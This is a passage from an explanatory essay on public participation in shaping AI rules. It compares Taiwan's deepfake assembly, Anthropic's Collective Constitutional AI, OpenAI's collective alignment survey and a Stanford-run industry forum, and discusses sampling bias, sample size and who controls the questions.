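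The ministry published participants' opinions from before and after the discussions, met technology companies in April, and said that the findings matched a draft anti-fraud law requiring advertisers to disclose deepfakes. Tang describes the assembly as part of how Taiwan developed its deepfake rule. The ministry's account doesn't identify any provision that participants added or changed, or mention paying them or checking their identities.

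### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. The public can therefore change a model's training by writing principles, without anyone having to compare thousands of answers.

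For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. They balanced the group by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which they could not track with the company's tools. They invited only people who said they had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. They argued that the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But far fewer may have both read about AI and talked about it.

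Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, then rewrote some of the 275 that remained.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the objection that this process (2026) amounts to a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent that. They used people's votes to sort them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and scored each statement as

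consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. If 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 89% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. The smaller group can therefore block a principle but can't impose one that the larger group dislikes. A minority too small to form its own group has little power to do either.

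In an open call, people with enough fake accounts could use this rule to reject every statement they disliked. If the accounts voted alike and formed a third group, a zero from that group would make the whole product zero. An invited panel makes this harder, but PureSpectrum's panel offers weaker protection than a random list of phone numbers, since someone with several panel accounts could get several invitations.

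Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the public's principles by training one model on them and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and scored similarly in language and mathematics. This is much better evidence of influence than most contributors to preference data get, although it shows the influence of the group rather than of any one person.

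The researchers published the principles and the anonymised votes. They collected no names, so participants stayed anonymous but could not be credited individually. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank the paid raters who later compared the models, but not the 1,002 people who wrote and voted on the rules.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI has also consulted invited groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked AI risks. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond.

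OpenAI's larger effort concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI doesn't say who recruited them, what they were paid or how it checked for duplicates.

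OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison is not fully independent, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

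A researcher and an AI system each proposed changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI published the data and described its decisions, but it did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant.

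### Six companies and 503 people

In November 2025, a larger collaboration asked 503 people in the United States and India to discuss how people should use AI agents. The results appeared in 2026. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but became more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to ask for approval before acting.

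Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, presents the forum as a possible blueprint for the industry. It doesn't name any product that Meta changed as a result. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

| Exercise | How organisers found people | Number taking part | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Commercial survey panel | 1,002 | Principles, anonymised votes, comparison of two models |
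| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Random text messages, plus about 50 professionals | 447 | Opinions before and after discussion, policy follow-up |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Recruiter not named | About 1,000 | Data, account of changes adopted and rejected |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Representative samples in two countries | 503 | Opinions, no named product changes |

### Who accepts an invitation?

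A random draw can produce a biased group without any cheating. Suppose 40% of the public prefers blunt answers from a chatbot and 60% prefers gentle ones. If 200,000 people are invited by text at random, and 1.2% of the first group and 0.6% of the second reply, the respondents will be 960 people who prefer blunt answers and 720 who prefer gentle ones. People who prefer blunt answers would then make up 57% of the respondents.

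Organisers usually respond by balancing or weighting the sample on traits such as age and region. This helps only if those traits are related to the preference. In the example, if young and old people liked blunt answers equally, balancing by age would leave the 57% almost unchanged. Taiwan's ministry adjusted its sample in this way and still got mostly graduates.

Paying people can raise the response rate and bring in those who can't afford to take part unpaid. When organisers draw names from a general list, only the people drawn receive the offer, so the organisers can pay generously with much less risk of attracting fake participants than in an open call. Commercial panels have less of this advantage because people can join them for the money.

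Choosing people by invitation or lot also doesn't ensure that they answer honestly. They can still paste the questions into a chatbot, particularly in a written survey like OpenAI's, though this is more awkward in a live discussion.

### Are a few hundred people enough?

A few hundred people are enough to show which of two answers the public prefers, provided they are a random sample and the public isn't almost evenly split. If the public prefers one answer by 55% to 45%, a sample of 447 would show a majority for the other answer less than 2% of the time.

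Smaller groups are much less reliable. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 exercise with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With the same 55 to 45 split, a sample of 202 would have the wrong majority about 7% of the time, and a sample of 52 about 19%. Small groups are also easier to corrupt, since just three people would make up more than 5% of the Colorado group.

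Even a large assembly contains few members of any small minority. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about nine people among the 447 participants in Taiwan's assembly. Organisers can invite more people from such groups and give each of them less weight in the total, but they have to decide in advance which groups matter.

A small group can still produce a lot of data. OpenAI's participants produced roughly 30,000 to 120,000 comparisons in total, counting six per ranking. But each person supplies a larger share of the data than they would in a bigger group.

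### Who controls the list and the questions?

The organiser of a draw has more power than the organiser of an open call. A company could invite people who already like its products, or choose questions that avoid its most disputed policies. OpenAI chose the requests its participants saw and decided which of their preferences to act on. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it meant the public could not vote on the idea.

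An organiser can make the draw checkable. It could publish a hash of the list of candidates, then use the numbers from a later public lottery to decide whom to invite. An auditor with access to the list could confirm that nobody had changed it or picked favourites. This wouldn't reveal whether the organiser had put fake people on the list, so the auditor would also need to check a sample of the names.

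Outsiders can also review the questions. For the forum on AI agents, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several academics checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The companies still decided what to do with the results.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang want to remove that control. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. They argue that evaluators hired by the laboratories and applying the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival. The same argument applies to an assembly that a laboratory pays for. But no single list covers everyone in the world, so even an assembly that made its decisions independently would still need the governments and phone companies that hold the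 national lists to help find its members.

### What about the people who care most?

If Taiwan's ministry picks 447 people from 20 million phone numbers, someone who cares deeply about deepfakes has about one chance in 45,000 of taking part. That person may know more about deepfakes than the people picked, or may have been harmed by them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the people AI harms most are well placed to recognise the harm.

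An open call also over-represents strong feelings, which are easy to fake. A collector can get the benefit of both methods by letting anyone submit arguments and examples but counting only the votes of people drawn at random. Fake accounts could then repeat an argument many times without adding any votes. The repetition could still make better arguments hard to find, so someone would have to remove the duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did with their participants' statements.

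This division doesn't fully satisfy someone who wants a vote as well as a hearing. For a rule that affects one group far more than others, such as a rule about how a chatbot should describe a disability, the collector could draw participants from that group instead of the whole population. The collector would then need a list of people with that disability, which is harder to obtain than a list of phone numbers and far more damaging if it leaks.
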